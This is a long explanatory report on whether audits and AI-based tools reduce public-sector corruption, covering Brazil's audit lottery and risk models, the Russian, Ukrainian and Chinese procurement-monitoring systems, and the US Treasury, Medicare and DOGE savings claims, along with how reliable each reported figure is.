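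Chile ranked among the world's 20 least corrupt countries at the time, so this problem can occur even in well-governed countries. The shift to choosing suppliers directly may also have increased the opportunity for corruption, since officials can then more easily favour friends.

### When officials do less

Chilean officials kept spending but bought differently. Officials can also protect themselves by doing less. The best-known evidence comes from China, where President Xi Jinping began a large anti-corruption campaign in late 2012. In *Frightened Mandarins*, Erik Wang studied 2,905 inspections of lower-level governments by provincial teams. He measured officials' productivity by the area of land they proposed for auction each month, using records of about 546,000 parcels. Chinese local governments rely heavily on land sales to finance and plan development.

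The area of land proposed fell by about 15% after a month with an inspection. When Wang compared inspected counties with others that had the same inspection history, the fall was 25–40%, and it was still large three and four months later. Revenue collection and environmental regulation suffered in similar ways.

Wang argues that officials everywhere rely on shortcuts, such as borrowing from one project's budget to finish another or filling in forms carelessly because there are too many of them. Inspectors can punish these shortcuts even though nobody pockets any money. Provincial leaders also tied inspectors' promotions to the number of cases they found. This gave Chinese officials a reason to do less, and they have a saying for it: "Do less work, make fewer mistakes; do no work, make no mistakes."

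Wang concluded that a fall in corruption was unlikely to explain the decline in land deals. He counted only auctions, which China had introduced to make land sales cleaner, and tested whether arrests and signs of suspicious land prices could account for the decline. These tests do not rule out the explanation, because they would miss corruption that led to no arrests or suspicious prices. The decline also does not necessarily mean that government got worse, since some of the projects may have been wasteful and others may have gone ahead later.

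In Brazil, Lichand and Fernandes could separate the effect of fear from that of lost opportunities for theft because the CGU had also randomly assigned some towns to receive training in public management. Training should reduce honest mistakes, but it should not make officials who have lost their bribes more willing to sign contracts. After the training, officials made fewer invoicing mistakes without cutting spending on new contracts, and contractors from elsewhere found it harder to expand in those towns. Lichand and Fernandes infer that fear of being called corrupt over a mistake partly explains the slowdown. But trained officials also seem to have learned which contracts were safest to inflate, so lost bribes mattered as well.

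It is unclear whether audits harmed Brazil's health services, because studies using different years and methods reach different results. Lichand and Fernandes report lower vaccination coverage, fewer hospital beds and more preventable deaths after nearby audits. Kömel found no effect on hospital beds, and Ramos, Nichter and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Anti-Corruption Audits on Early-Life Mortality*, present evidence that the audits improved health outcomes.

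Slowdown is not inevitable in China either. Tu, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Does Anti-Corruption Enforcement Trigger Bureaucratic Slack in China?*, argue that it depends on the institutions officials work in, and on one administrative reform in particular. *From Gray Income to Maternal and Infant Health Gains* reports that spending on obstetrics and gynaecology in Chinese hospitals rose 18% after inspections aimed at bribes and unofficial payments. Wang warns that China may be an extreme case, partly because its inspectors also police political loyalty and party discipline. Inspections that cover only money should therefore frighten fewer people.

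### What full AI coverage would change

Software that read every public record in a country would remove some of these responses. Contractors could not escape it by moving to the next town, and nobody could wait for the inspectors to leave. It could catch some nepotism by comparing payrolls with family registers, where those exist. In a Javanese village, there were probably no written lists of workers or relatives to compare. Such software would also give officials more reason to shift corruption to where records do not show it, for example by accepting bad work that is perfectly documented.

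Auditing every contract would probably make the Chilean problem worse if the checklist stayed the same. For the invented buyer with a 2% chance of a mistake per step, choosing an auction with 53 steps over a direct contract with five adds about 0.04 recorded mistakes per contract if auditors examine 4% of contracts. If software examines every contract, it adds nearly one. The incentive to avoid auctions therefore grows 25-fold without any increase in corruption.

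Officials would probably become more fearful too, since they could no longer hope that a harmless shortcut would go unnoticed. None of these studies tested permanent monitoring, and officials might relax if they saw that honest mistakes had no consequences. But that would mean more work for the same human reviewers, who would have to distinguish mistakes from theft and say so promptly.

Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies that would suit software. Auditors could check only a random sample of the steps in an auction, so that auctions and direct contracts face equal scrutiny. They could also examine the justifications for direct contracts more closely, audit public bodies more often if they rely heavily on such contracts, and reduce the penalties for small mistakes in an auction. Auditors would then record fewer infractions in total, so an audit office that measures its success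 by that number would have to change its target.

A machine-learning model can also reproduce the bias, even without a checklist. Suppose auctions and direct contracts are equally corrupt, but auditors have recorded infractions in 40 of every 100 auctions and 20 of every 100 direct contracts because they checked the auctions twice as thoroughly. A model that uses these infractions as its labels will learn that auctions are twice as risky. Auditors who follow the model will examine more auctions and find more infractions there, which will seem to confirm the model when engineers retrain it. An official who invents an emergency to award a direct contract to a friend will get a low risk score. To avoid this, auditors would have to examine a random sample of both kinds of contract equally thoroughly, and engineers would have to train the model on the results.

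## Can AI find corruption better than random audits?

A lottery sends auditors to many honest places. In Brazil's lottery, auditors found severe corruption in a little under half of the municipalities they visited. If software could identify from the accounts which municipalities were likely to be corrupt, the same auditors could find more corruption. But software trained on past audits also learns the auditors' habits, as in the example of auctions and direct contracts. Training it on Brazil's lottery audits avoids much of this problem because the municipalities were chosen at random.

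Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, trained a model on the lottery's results. They estimate that audits targeted by the model could find almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits. The working paper, *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy* (2021), describes the simulation behind this estimate, and the published article's online appendix has newer accuracy figures.

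### Training a model on the lottery

The labels came from an earlier team of economists, who had read the CGU's reports on the 1,481 municipalities audited between 2003 and 2009. They marked a municipality as corrupt if auditors had found a severe irregularity, such as illegal procurement, fraud, favouritism or over-invoicing. By this measure, 42% of municipalities were corrupt at their first audit. By a looser measure that also counted possible mismanagement, 76% were corrupt. Ash and his co-authors thought this share was too high for the looser measure to be useful.

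The model's inputs were the yearly budgets that the Finance Ministry publishes for every municipality. Each budget has 797 lines covering spending, revenue, assets and debts. The 5,299 budgets that auditors had examined were labelled using the results of those audits.

The model is a set of boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a prediction. For example, one question might be whether a town spent more than a certain amount on agriculture and, if so, the next might be whether it collected less than a certain amount in property tax. One tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds trees one at a time, training each on the remaining errors. The finished models had 64 trees on average, with about 12,200 questions and endpoints in total.

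A model this large can memorise its training data, so the researchers tested it on budgets it had not seen. They split the labelled budgets into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. In the published version, the model flagged 1,734 budgets as corrupt, and auditors had found corruption in 1,248 (72%) of them. It missed 993 (44%) of the 2,241 corrupt budgets.

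Simpler methods did much worse. Logistic regression, which multiplies each budget line by a fixed weight and adds up the results, had a precision of 51%, compared with 42% for picking budgets at random.

The more accurate model is also much harder to explain to a mayor who asks why it picked his town. It used 454 of the 797 budget lines, and only 55 of those always moved the predicted risk in one direction. It used agricultural spending the most. Changing that line by a typical amount (one standard deviation) could lower a town's predicted risk by up to 25 percentage points or raise it by up to 58, depending on the rest of the budget.

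### The simulated audits

In the years studied, the CGU audited about 203 of Brazil's 5,563 municipalities a year and found 95 of them corrupt. Ash and colleagues simulated a different policy, in which the CGU ranks all municipalities by predicted risk and audits the top 203. To see what those audits would have found, they looked at municipalities the lottery had already drawn, where the auditors' findings were known. These are the working paper's figures:

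| | Lottery | Targeted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Audits a year | 203 | 203 |
| Share of audits that find corruption | 46.6% | 85.6% |
| Corrupt municipalities found | 95 | 174 |
| Yearly chance of an audit for a corrupt municipality | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Audits needed to find 95 corrupt municipalities | 203 | 111 |

A version that audits each political party's mayors at the same rate does nearly as well, at 83.6%.

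Targeting nearly doubles the chance that a corrupt municipality is audited, but with the same number of auditors, the gain cannot get much larger. If 46.6% of municipalities are corrupt, there are about 2,600 of them, and 203 perfectly chosen audits would reach only 7.8%. Even with the model's targeting, about 93% of corrupt municipalities would escape an audit in any given year.

Targeting helps more when corruption is rarer, because a lottery then sends more audits to places that aren't corrupt. Ash and colleagues also tried labels based on the irregularity measure of Avis and his co-authors, counting only the worst quarter of municipalities as corrupt. Simulated targeting found 137 of these a year, compared with 40 for the lottery.

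These figures count municipalities rather than money, so a town with one rigged tender counts the same as a town whose mayor stole the entire school budget.

### Is 86% too high?

The researchers split their data in a way that can let the model do well without learning anything about corruption. One audit covers several years of spending, so several budgets from the same town carry the same label. If the 2004 and 2006 budgets are in the training data and the 2005 budget is in the test data, the model can predict the label by recognising the town.

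The researchers checked for this by holding out whole municipalities. They measured the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen corrupt case above a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In the working paper, the AUC fell from 0.78 with the original split to 0.62 with whole municipalities held out (0.63 in the published version). A model using only demographic facts, such as income and the types of local jobs, scored 0.59. The held-out figures are the relevant ones for a town that nobody has audited before, and they suggest that budget data adds only a little to what a census already shows.

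Strangely, the simulated audits did almost as well with whole municipalities held out, and 82% of targeted audits still found corruption. The model may be very good at spotting the most extreme cases and poor at sorting the rest. Alternatively, the result may be inflated. The working paper describes scoring every municipality with all five trained models, four of which would have trained on any given audited town. If the simulation used these scores, many of its successes were towns whose audit results were in the training data. Ash and colleagues do not say whether they excluded those towns.

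If the scores of corrupt and clean towns follow two bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.63, roughly 70% of the 203 highest-scoring towns, or about 142, would be corrupt. This rough estimate is still about 50% more than the lottery finds, but well short of double.

There is some evidence that the model's predictions reflect what officials do. Federal transfers to Brazilian municipalities jump at certain population thresholds, and earlier research using the audits found that the extra money increases corruption. In 4,708 municipalities that had never been audited, Ash and colleagues found that the extra money also raised *predicted* corruption, while a model trained only on demographics showed no such rise. Because the extra money appears in the budget, the model could simply be detecting the money itself, so they scrambled the line that records the transfer, and the result held. However,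 they did not scramble other lines that the money raises, such as total revenue.

Another check used towns that auditors had visited twice. A ten-point rise in predicted risk between audits was associated with only about a two-point rise in actual corruption, and the result is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The model would also have a smaller advantage over an experienced auditor, who probably has a good idea of which town halls to visit, than it has over a lottery. Ash and colleagues acknowledge this but had no Brazilian data on how well experts choose. They suggest that experts choosing targets would face political pressure, whereas anyone could inspect a published algorithm. In 2016, after the period they studied, Brazil began choosing some municipalities by a risk score built from earlier audits.

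### Learning without a lottery

Few countries have random audits like Brazil's to train a model on, so researchers usually use records of investigations or convictions instead. Ash and colleagues cite a Spanish study that predicted which of 52 provinces would have a corruption case in a given year, and a Colombian study that predicted investigations across a sample of 2 million public contracts. But a province with no recorded cases may still have corruption that no prosecutor is looking for.

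Suppose corruption is equally common in a country's construction and health offices, but its anti-corruption agency employs ten construction specialists and one health specialist. Of its 100 convictions, 90 are in construction. A model trained on these convictions that treats everyone else as clean will learn to rate health offices as low-risk, and it will appear accurate when tested on further convictions from the same agency.

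One improvement is to treat unexamined cases as unknown instead of clean. In positive-unlabelled learning, a model is given confirmed examples of only one kind, along with many cases that could be of either kind, and estimates how many of those resemble the confirmed examples. *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning* (Goryunova, Baklanov and Ianovski, 2021) applied this method to small Russian government purchases from 2014 to 2018. About 48% of the auctions had attracted only one bidder. Researchers often treat a single bid as a sign of corruption, although the town may have only one supplier.

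Goryunova and her co-authors had no confirmed corruption to learn from, so they worked from the other end. They assumed that every auction with several bidders was fair, and asked how many single-bidder auctions could be of the same kind. The highest possible share is

α\* = the smallest value, over all types of auction, of (how common the type is among single-bidder auctions ÷ how common it is among fair auctions)

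In an invented example, 20% of winning firms in fair auctions bid exactly the maximum price the buyer would accept, and 80% bid less. In single-bidder auctions, 60% bid the maximum and 40% bid less. The ratios are 60/20 = 3 and 40/80 = 0.5, so α\* is 0.5. At most half of the single-bidder auctions can be fair, because if more were, more than 40% of all single-bidder auctions would have winning bids below the maximum.

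With the real data, which described each auction by ten features, α\* was 46%. The other 54% look different from competitive auctions. The most unusual group contains about 170,000 bids, nearly all at exactly the maximum price. Some came from firms that had never dealt with the buyer. This resembles a known fraud in which someone creates a company to take one contract. Others came from established firms that knew the buyer well, which could mean a corrupt relationship or an honest local monopoly.

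The 54% therefore measures how many auctions look odd, and nobody checked it against audits or convictions. It also rests on two strong assumptions, which the paper acknowledges. The first is that auctions with several bidders are fair, but a corrupt buyer can register fake competitors. The second is that the auctions treated as fair are a random sample of all fair auctions, but an honest auction in a remote town with one supplier will look very different from a competitive one in Moscow.

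The same assumption is a problem when the confirmed cases are convictions. In the invented country, positive-unlabelled learning would correctly treat the health offices as unknown. But under the assumption that the 100 convictions were a random sample of all corruption, it would still estimate that 90% was in construction. Correcting that estimate requires a sample that investigators did not choose.

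### Labels from text

Software can produce labels more cheaply by reading documents. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (Muço, 2025) builds a corruption index from the CGU's reports on 2,194 inspections between 2003 and 2011. It uses a dictionary of terms to separate severe irregularities, such as fraud or a ghost firm, from milder ones, such as missing details about a pupil. The index combines the number of severe irregularities with the total number of irregularities and the report's pages, lines and images, on the assumption that auditors write more when they find more.

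Two academic teams had already counted corrupt acts in some of these reports by hand. Where their counts matched exactly or to within one act, the index explained 71–73% of the variation in them. But the counts matched exactly for only 34 municipalities, and the calculation gives each Brazilian state its own adjustment. With up to 26 adjustments for 34 municipalities, a good fit is not very surprising. Across each team's full set of reports, the index explained 38% of the variation in one team's counts and 49% in the other's. It explained only 31% of the variation in the auditors' own counts of severe irregularities.

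Part of the disagreement is over what counts as severe. Auditors grade an irregularity mainly by how much money the government could lose, while academics look at the kind of act. Ash and colleagues trained a model on each of their two sets of labels, and the models' predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5, so a town could be high-risk under one definition but not the other.

Muço also trained two standard classifiers on hand-made labels, and they ranked municipalities almost identically to the dictionary. Muço prefers the dictionary to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because it is cheaper, easier to inspect, and gives results that will not change when a company updates its product. Software that reads audit reports measures what auditors have already found. It could supply labels for a model like Ash's, but it cannot by itself choose whom to audit next.

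Language models can also create labels where no audit has taken place. *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (Babarytskyi, Bilova and Babarytskyi, 2026) examines 16,103 food purchases on Prozorro, Ukraine's public procurement system. The software converts prices to a common unit, such as hryvnias per kilogram, groups similar goods, and looks for prices far from the middle of each group. A second model ranks the unusual prices by how likely a reviewer is to confirm them. The reviewer was a language model that labelled 400 items by following written instructions. A person without audit expertise checked 80 of its labels.

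The ranking model scored 0.81 on average precision, which reaches 1 when every confirmed case is at the top of the list, compared with 0.51 for the best statistical rule. But when the person's corrections replaced the language model's labels, the gain shrank to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant, so the ranking model may have partly learned to match the language model's judgments. Of the 54 confirmed cases, 31 were data errors rather than overpriced food, such as the price of a whole order entered as the price of one item. An auditor would want to know about these errors, but they are not corruption.

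Text from the public is another possible source. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026) describes software that finds accusations in comments on Ecuadorian procurement. Its developers say that language models are still rare in corruption detection and that reliable labels are scarce. Accusations could help make up for the shortage of labels, but losing bidders have a motive to make them, and people may not bother to complain in places where nobody expects an answer.

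### When officials learn what the model reads

Ash's simulation assumes that mayors won't change their bookkeeping once the audits start, but they probably would. A town hall writes its own budget, so someone who knows which patterns attract auditors can move a payment to another line. Ash and colleagues expect the model's errors to favour shrewder mayors, and they say the simulated gains are probably an upper limit on long-run deterrence.

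Some models would be easier to fool than others. In the Russian auctions, a bid at exactly the maximum price was almost a requirement for landing in the most suspicious group. A corrupt firm that learned this could probably avoid the group by bidding 1% less. The Brazilian model is harder to fool by guesswork, because most budget lines can raise or lower the score. But if the government published the model, a consultant could run thousands of versions of a town's accounts through it and submit the one with the lowest score.

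Publication has advantages too. Officials who know exactly what data the model uses have more reason to avoid any corruption that would be hard to move elsewhere in the accounts. The public could also check that the model does not single anyone out unfairly, and Ash and colleagues see this openness as the main advantage over having experts choose whom to audit. But the same openness also helps corrupt officials. Secrecy would slow them down, though they could still learn something from who gets audited. Retraining the model every year would help, since it could adapt to new tricks sooner than a rulebook could. An audit office could also publish each year's model only after replacing it, although that would not help much if the old and new models were similar.

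### Keeping some audits random

Retraining needs new labels, and targeted audits supply them only for towns the model already rates as high-risk. If corrupt mayors find a method that the model rates as low-risk, no auditor will visit them and the method will never appear in the training data. Officials in towns with low scores would also know that they were safe from audits. Ash and colleagues warn that this could encourage corruption, and recommend keeping some audits random.

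The calculation below uses the working paper's detection rates, which may be too high, and a hypothetical split of 150 targeted and 53 random audits.

| Policy | Corrupt municipalities found | Yearly chance of an audit for a low-scoring town | Audits chosen by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 random | 95 | 3.6% | 203 |
| 203 targeted | 174 | 0% | 0 |
| 150 targeted, 53 random | About 153 | 1.0% | 53 |

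The mixed policy finds about 21 fewer corrupt municipalities than pure targeting, but every mayor faces some risk of audit, and the government gets 53 results from municipalities chosen without the model. Those results would estimate the national corruption rate only to within about 13 percentage points in a single year, or 7 points over four years, and they are few compared with the 1,481 labeled municipalities the original model needed. A government that kept only a handful of random audits would have little idea whether its model still worked. Ash and colleagues do not recommend a particular split between random and targeted audits, because it depends on how much each kind deters corruption, which nobody has measured.

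They suggest randomized trials of how targeting works in practice. Neither their study nor the Russian and Ukrainian ones sent auditors to places that a model had picked. A government with a mixed system could run this test by comparing what auditors find in towns picked by lottery, by the model and, ideally, by experienced auditors. The visiting auditors should not know how a town was chosen. In the Ukrainian study, labelling confirmed more of the earlier system's flags when its verdict was visible than when it was hidden.

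## What have governments' AI audit systems achieved?

The models in the previous section flagged suspicious towns and auctions only in research. Governments have used software on real payments and contracts, and some report results in the billions. How much of this concerns corruption depends on whom the software checks.

Some tools check officials by analyzing the contracts they award and the payments they approve. Others check people outside government who claim money from it or owe it money, such as benefit claimants, taxpayers and doctors who bill public health insurance. A claimant who invents a dependent child commits fraud, but catching her doesn't reduce corruption because no official has misused an office.

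Most of the reported savings probably come from checks on people outside government, such as benefit claimants, rather than on officials. A benefits agency applies the same rules to millions of people, so one good check can stop thousands of bad claims before the agency pays them. A rigged road contract has to be caught individually, and it comes with paperwork made to look legitimate and an official who will defend it.

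*U.S. GAO's Fraud Estimates* (Donovan, Dunahoo and colleagues, 2026), by staff of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, puts federal losses to fraud at $233 billion to $521 billion a year, or 3–7% of spending. Fraudsters took an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion from unemployment insurance alone between April 2020 and May 2023, or 10–15% of the benefits paid. Corrupt officials account for an unknown share of the total federal losses and probably very little of the unemployment insurance fraud.

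### Payment checks in the United States

The US Treasury, which sends out payments for most federal agencies, announced in October 2024 that its anti-fraud work had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in a year, up from about $650 million the year before. Machine learning accounted for $1 billion of this by helping staff spot fraudulent Treasury cheques sooner and recover the money. The rest came from wider screening of payments, closer attention to risky ones and changes to the payment schedule.

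The Treasury compared its results only with the previous year's. Cheque fraud was rising fast across the country at the time, so part of the increase may just mean there was more theft to find.

Since 2011, the Fraud Prevention System at Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, has screened claims from doctors and medical suppliers and passed suspicious ones to investigators. Congress required the health department's inspector general to check the savings. For the system's second year, Medicare identified about $211 million in savings, and the inspector general certified $54 million. The certified savings were $1.34 for every dollar spent, compared with about $5 using Medicare's figure. No other system described here has had its savings checked this way, and it would be optimistic to assume that their totals would shrink any less.

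### The spending reviews since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that reviewed contracts, grants, leases and staff records across federal agencies. Its staff used language models for some of the sorting, including at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where a tool helped choose contracts to cancel. The agencies made the cancellations. DOGE staff were looking for waste, and much of what they cut was spending the new administration did not want. Few cancellations followed an accusation that an official had stolen anything.

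By October 2025 DOGE claimed to have saved $214 billion, but journalists who checked its claims found far less. In August 2025, when DOGE was claiming $52.8 billion in savings from cancelled contracts, Politico could match $32.7 billion of this to federal records and estimated that cancelling those contracts had saved about $1.4 billion. The New York Times had already found that DOGE listed an $8 million contract as $8 billion.

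Much of the gap comes from counting contract ceilings. A ceiling is the most that an agency may spend under a contract, and agencies often spend much less. Suppose a contract has a ceiling of $100 million, the agency expects to spend $20 million in total, and it has already spent $15 million when DOGE cancels the contract. The government saves at most $5 million, but the saving counted against the ceiling is $85 million.

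The reviews reached nearly every agency within months, so there is no comparison group. Total federal spending rose by about 4% in the 2025 fiscal year, but pensions, health care and interest drove most of the increase, so the total is weak evidence of whether the reviews worked. In November 2025 the government's personnel chief told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

### Brazil's Alice

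The CGU, the Brazilian comptroller's office that runs the audit lottery, has a tool called Alice that scans the notices and attached documents federal buyers publish for their tenders. Every day, Alice emails auditors alerts about signs of trouble, such as a clause that few firms could satisfy or a bidder whom the government has barred from contracts. An auditor decides whether to contact the buyer, who can correct, suspend or cancel the tender.

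Alice reviews tenders before anyone signs a contract. This avoids the weakest step in the formula for the chance of punishment, because a tender can be stopped without a prosecutor, proof of intent or a court. However, the official who wrote the suspicious clause may face no consequence beyond having to rewrite it, so Alice may do more to prevent individual thefts than to deter people from attempting them.

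The CGU reports that buyers have suspended or cancelled tenders worth billions of reais after alerts. That value differs from the money saved. If a buyer cancels a R$10 million tender whose price was inflated by a quarter, then buys the same goods for R$8 million, the public saves R$2 million. If the fault was a careless clause that no firm meant to exploit, stopping the tender saves nothing and delays the purchase.

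Alice's effect would be hard to measure now because it covers every federal buyer on the purchasing site. Nobody appears to have compared similar buyers with and without it.

The CGU's risk scores are a better candidate. Since 2016, the CGU has chosen some of the municipalities it audits with a "vulnerability matrix" instead of a lottery. The matrix combines indicators such as a municipality's level of development, the federal money it receives, its transparency and the findings of earlier audits. The CGU also kept choosing some municipalities by lottery, and the same auditors visit both groups and publish the same kind of report. Researchers could therefore test whether audits chosen by score uncover more corruption than audits chosen at random, though not whether the scores deter corruption. No such comparison seems to have been published.

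### Ukraine's volunteers

In 2016, Ukraine moved its public purchasing onto a single website, Prozorro, where anyone can see the tenders, bids and contracts. Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption group, built Dozorro, a monitoring site on top of Prozorro where suppliers and citizens comment on tenders and local activists investigate them.

In 2018 Dozorro added a model that learned from about 20 experts' judgments of some 3,500 tenders to pick out similar ones. Activists review the tenders it selects, and their verdicts become new training data. They can complain to the buyer, the state audit service or the police, but none of them has to agree. The audit service also has its own automatic risk indicators. When its auditors confirm a violation, the buyer must correct it or challenge the finding in court.

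Dozorro reported early on that, compared with its earlier methods, the model had found 26% more tenders with a badly justified winner and 298% more with signs of collusion between bidders. These figures count suspicious tenders, so they do not show how many were corrupt or whether buyers behaved any better.

Researchers have evaluated Ukraine's e-procurement platform more than its software. Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder (2019), in *Examining the Impact of E-Procurement in Ukraine*, compared competitive tenders from before and after the switch to the platform and found some evidence of more bidders, lower costs and quicker purchases. Other reforms were under way at the same time, so the switch may not account for all of these improvements.

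In January 2023 the journalist Yuriy Nikolov exposed the best-known scandal in Ukrainian government purchasing since Russia's full-scale invasion. He published a defence ministry contract that priced eggs for soldiers at 17 hryvnias each, more than twice the price in Kyiv shops. A deputy minister resigned within days. Wartime rules had kept such contracts off the public site, so neither Dozorro's model nor its volunteers could have checked the price.

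### China's discipline inspectors

China is applying such software to officials on a much larger scale. The main users are the Communist Party's discipline inspection commissions, which share staff with the state's supervisory commissions. They investigate officials, punish them under party rules, and can detain them for questioning without a court order. The cases they open are therefore investigations, and the people they discipline may never have stood trial.

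China's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection called in early 2026 for the use of big data and AI to oversee tenders, according to *整治招投标领域腐败，中央纪委出手了* (中国新闻周刊 [China News Weekly], 2026). In July, the inspectors posted to the customs service built a module with 65 screening models, which cover 25 points in the tender process and draw on more than 40,000 customs projects. The state planning agency and seven other agencies also issued guidelines that call for AI to flag irregular documents and monitor the committees that score bids, as The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports. Selected provinces and cities were to start during 2026, according to Zhu's *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding* (2026).

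Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, started earlier. Its system for monitoring local officials went online in 2021. According to *用AI查贪官* (马江博说趋势, 2026), a commentary that quotes the inspectors' own newspaper, the system draws on 153 government databases and runs more than 2,900 models. Most of these models are rules that people wrote. The inspectors reviewed more than 1,000 past cases and turned the methods they found into about 300 rules. Large language models mainly help with paperwork and guidance.

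In the Zhejiang city of Jiangshan, the software reviewed old records of a street-lighting project and reported possible bid-rigging because the winner, one of 26 bidders, had an abnormally high score. Investigators found that the technical requirements matched equipment that the winner's boss had proposed, and that an official named Feng Jiang had spoken on the firm's behalf and shared a payment of 500,000 yuan. In November 2025, a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for taking bribes. The tender file was complete, so a clerk checking for missing documents would have passed it.

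By August 2025 the Zhejiang system had issued 198,000 red alerts. The inspectors say they verified 73% of them, turned 59,000 into leads for investigation, and recovered 1.409 billion yuan. These figures cover far more than tenders. If 73% is right, about 145,000 alerts identified real problems, but fewer than half of those became leads. Much of what the inspectors verified may have been mistakes and overpayments. Some of it was benefit fraud. For example, a village official in Ningbo had drawn more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment benefit while receiving a public subsidy. China's counts combine the two kinds of checking that the United States keeps separate.

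The recoveries average about 7,000 yuan ($1,000) per alert. Zhejiang's governments spend about 1.2 trillion yuan a year, so the system recovered roughly 0.03% of their spending over four years. Little corruption may show up in records, or the rules may miss most of what does. Or the main benefit may be deterrence, which nobody has measured.

### Sichuan and the 35 bids

In an essay that Cowhig (2026) translated into English, the academic Lü Jingsheng writes that Xuyong, a county in Sichuan province, compared nearly ten years of records from rural development projects. Lü writes that after software raised alerts, investigators identified 35 abnormal winning bids, opened cases against seven people and detained one. The essay appeared on a nationalist website, and in it Lü argues for more AI in anti-corruption work. It is the only source for these figures, so they deserve less confidence than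 the ones below, which inspectors themselves gave to newspapers.

Sichuan's province-wide platform is better documented. *四川仁寿县依托大数据让监督更精准* (2026), from the party's main newspaper, People's Daily, follows one alert from start to finish. In Renshou county, the software flagged non-slip mats that officials had bought at several times the market price for a scheme to make homes safer for old people. Investigators checked eight products and found all of them overpriced. They collected wholesale prices from the same period and traced who had approved the purchase, accepted the goods and released the money.

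The software had found an odd price for mats. Two officials at first replied that the mats were of a different size and quality, which could have been true. They admitted the offence only after investigators ruled this out by showing them quotes for the identical product. They had skipped the required comparison of three suppliers and let the seller inflate its prices, at a cost of 228,000 yuan.

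Across the province, inspectors handled 290,000 alerts in 2026, and the share of new cases that began with data monitoring rose from 6.3% to 28.19% during the year. The software may be finding cases that nobody would have reported, but the share would also rise if inspectors ran complaints through the platform and then recorded them as cases that began with data monitoring.

The case totals from a campaign in Jiangxi province don't show how much data alerts contributed. 熊 and 焦 (2026), in *江西整治高标准农田建设突出问题 累计立案2018人、留置232人*, report that inspectors looking into farmland improvement opened cases against 2,018 people and detained 232. The inspectors had 2,600 data alerts to work from, but they also reopened every lead on the subject since 2017 and investigated each arrested official's associates, while auditors and police ran their own operations.

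### The company with no builders

The most detailed Chinese case is from Wuhan. The inspectors published it in their own newspaper, 中国纪检监察报, in *靶向整治维修资金管理突出问题* (1 November 2026). The case concerns the funds that flat owners pay into for major repairs, which local housing officials help to administer.

The city's inspectors put together four sets of data: the repair records of housing estates, information on key construction workers, personnel records of housing officials, and the log of what each official did on the approval system. They then wrote five rules. The software raises an alert when

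- several bidders belong to the same owner;
- bidders in one area seem to be colluding;
- an estate applies again and again to repair the same fault;
- too many repairs count as emergencies;
- the log of the approval system shows unusual activity.

One alert concerned a building company that had cut its registered capital from 50 million yuan to 10 million and had paid in none of it. In five years it had won 116 repair projects on 84 estates, worth 66.1 million yuan, although it had only a few employees and no building crew. An auditor who opened any one of the project files would probably have found nothing wrong, because each project looked complete on paper. The mismatch between the company's workload and its size showed only when somebody compared the files with a list of its staff.

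The inspectors found that the company had rigged bids and taken repair money with the help of others. The approval log led them to the head of the property management section in a district's housing bureau, who had been telling staff how to process applications and had improper financial dealings with a construction firm. Within a month they were investigating nine officials. Since the system began in August, it has produced 260 alerts and 65 leads, and the inspectors have opened cases against 107 people and disciplined 57. The counts do not separate officials from company staff or show how many of the 57 received more than a warning.

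Here the software seems to have found something that ordinary audits would have missed. This is good evidence that such a system can detect corruption, but it comes from a city that chose to publicise its success. Newspapers rarely report flags that lead to no finding. An exception is 东南网's *从“人海”到“数智” 上杭县交通运输局依托大数据强化交通工程建设招投标监管* (2026), a news item from Fujian province. Software flagged two road and transport projects in Shanghang county because of signs such as similar prices or bidders who often appeared together. Officials compared the bidders' documents, deposits, internet addresses and the computers used to prepare their files. So far they have found no clear bid-rigging.

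### Looking back through old files

*AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026), an interview on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网) with Wang Conghu, a procurement scholar at Renmin University, reports that at least four Chinese provinces and cities are using AI to re-examine old construction projects. Anhui is reviewing every project since 2021. In its capital, Hefei, a model has analyzed more than 200,000 bid documents and provided technical support in 324 bid-rigging cases that the police solved. It is unknown how many of those cases the police would have solved without it.

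Later software can recheck tenders that stay on file, which could deter officials in a way that an audit lottery cannot. A Brazilian mayor who isn't drawn for a few years is fairly safe, because the auditors look only at recent transfers. But the threat also affects honest officials, who cannot know which of their old decisions a future model will flag. Wang has noticed that some public bodies now hesitate even to hold ordinary meetings with companies. This is one scholar's impression, but it is consistent with the slowdown that followed inspections of Chinese land deals.

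### Whose numbers these are

| System | Main result reported | Who counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury payment checks | $4 billion prevented or recovered in a year | The Treasury | The year before |
| Medicare claim screening | $54 million saved in its second year | Medicare, corrected by an inspector general | No group without it |
| DOGE spending reviews | $214 billion saved | DOGE | Nothing |
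| Alice, Brazil | Billions of reais in tenders stopped | The CGU | Nothing |
| Risk scores, Brazil | Audits of high-scoring towns | The CGU | Nothing published, though lottery audits exist |
| Dozorro, Ukraine | More suspicious tenders found | The group that runs it | Its earlier methods |
| Zhejiang | 198,000 alerts, 1.409 billion yuan recovered | The inspectors | Nothing |
| Sichuan | 28.19% of cases begun through data | The inspectors | The start of the year |
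| Wuhan | 107 people with cases opened | The inspectors | Nothing |

Nearly all of these numbers come from the bodies that run the systems. Some also count suspected cases rather than proven ones. The published results from Jingmen, in Hubei province, include only flags and leads.

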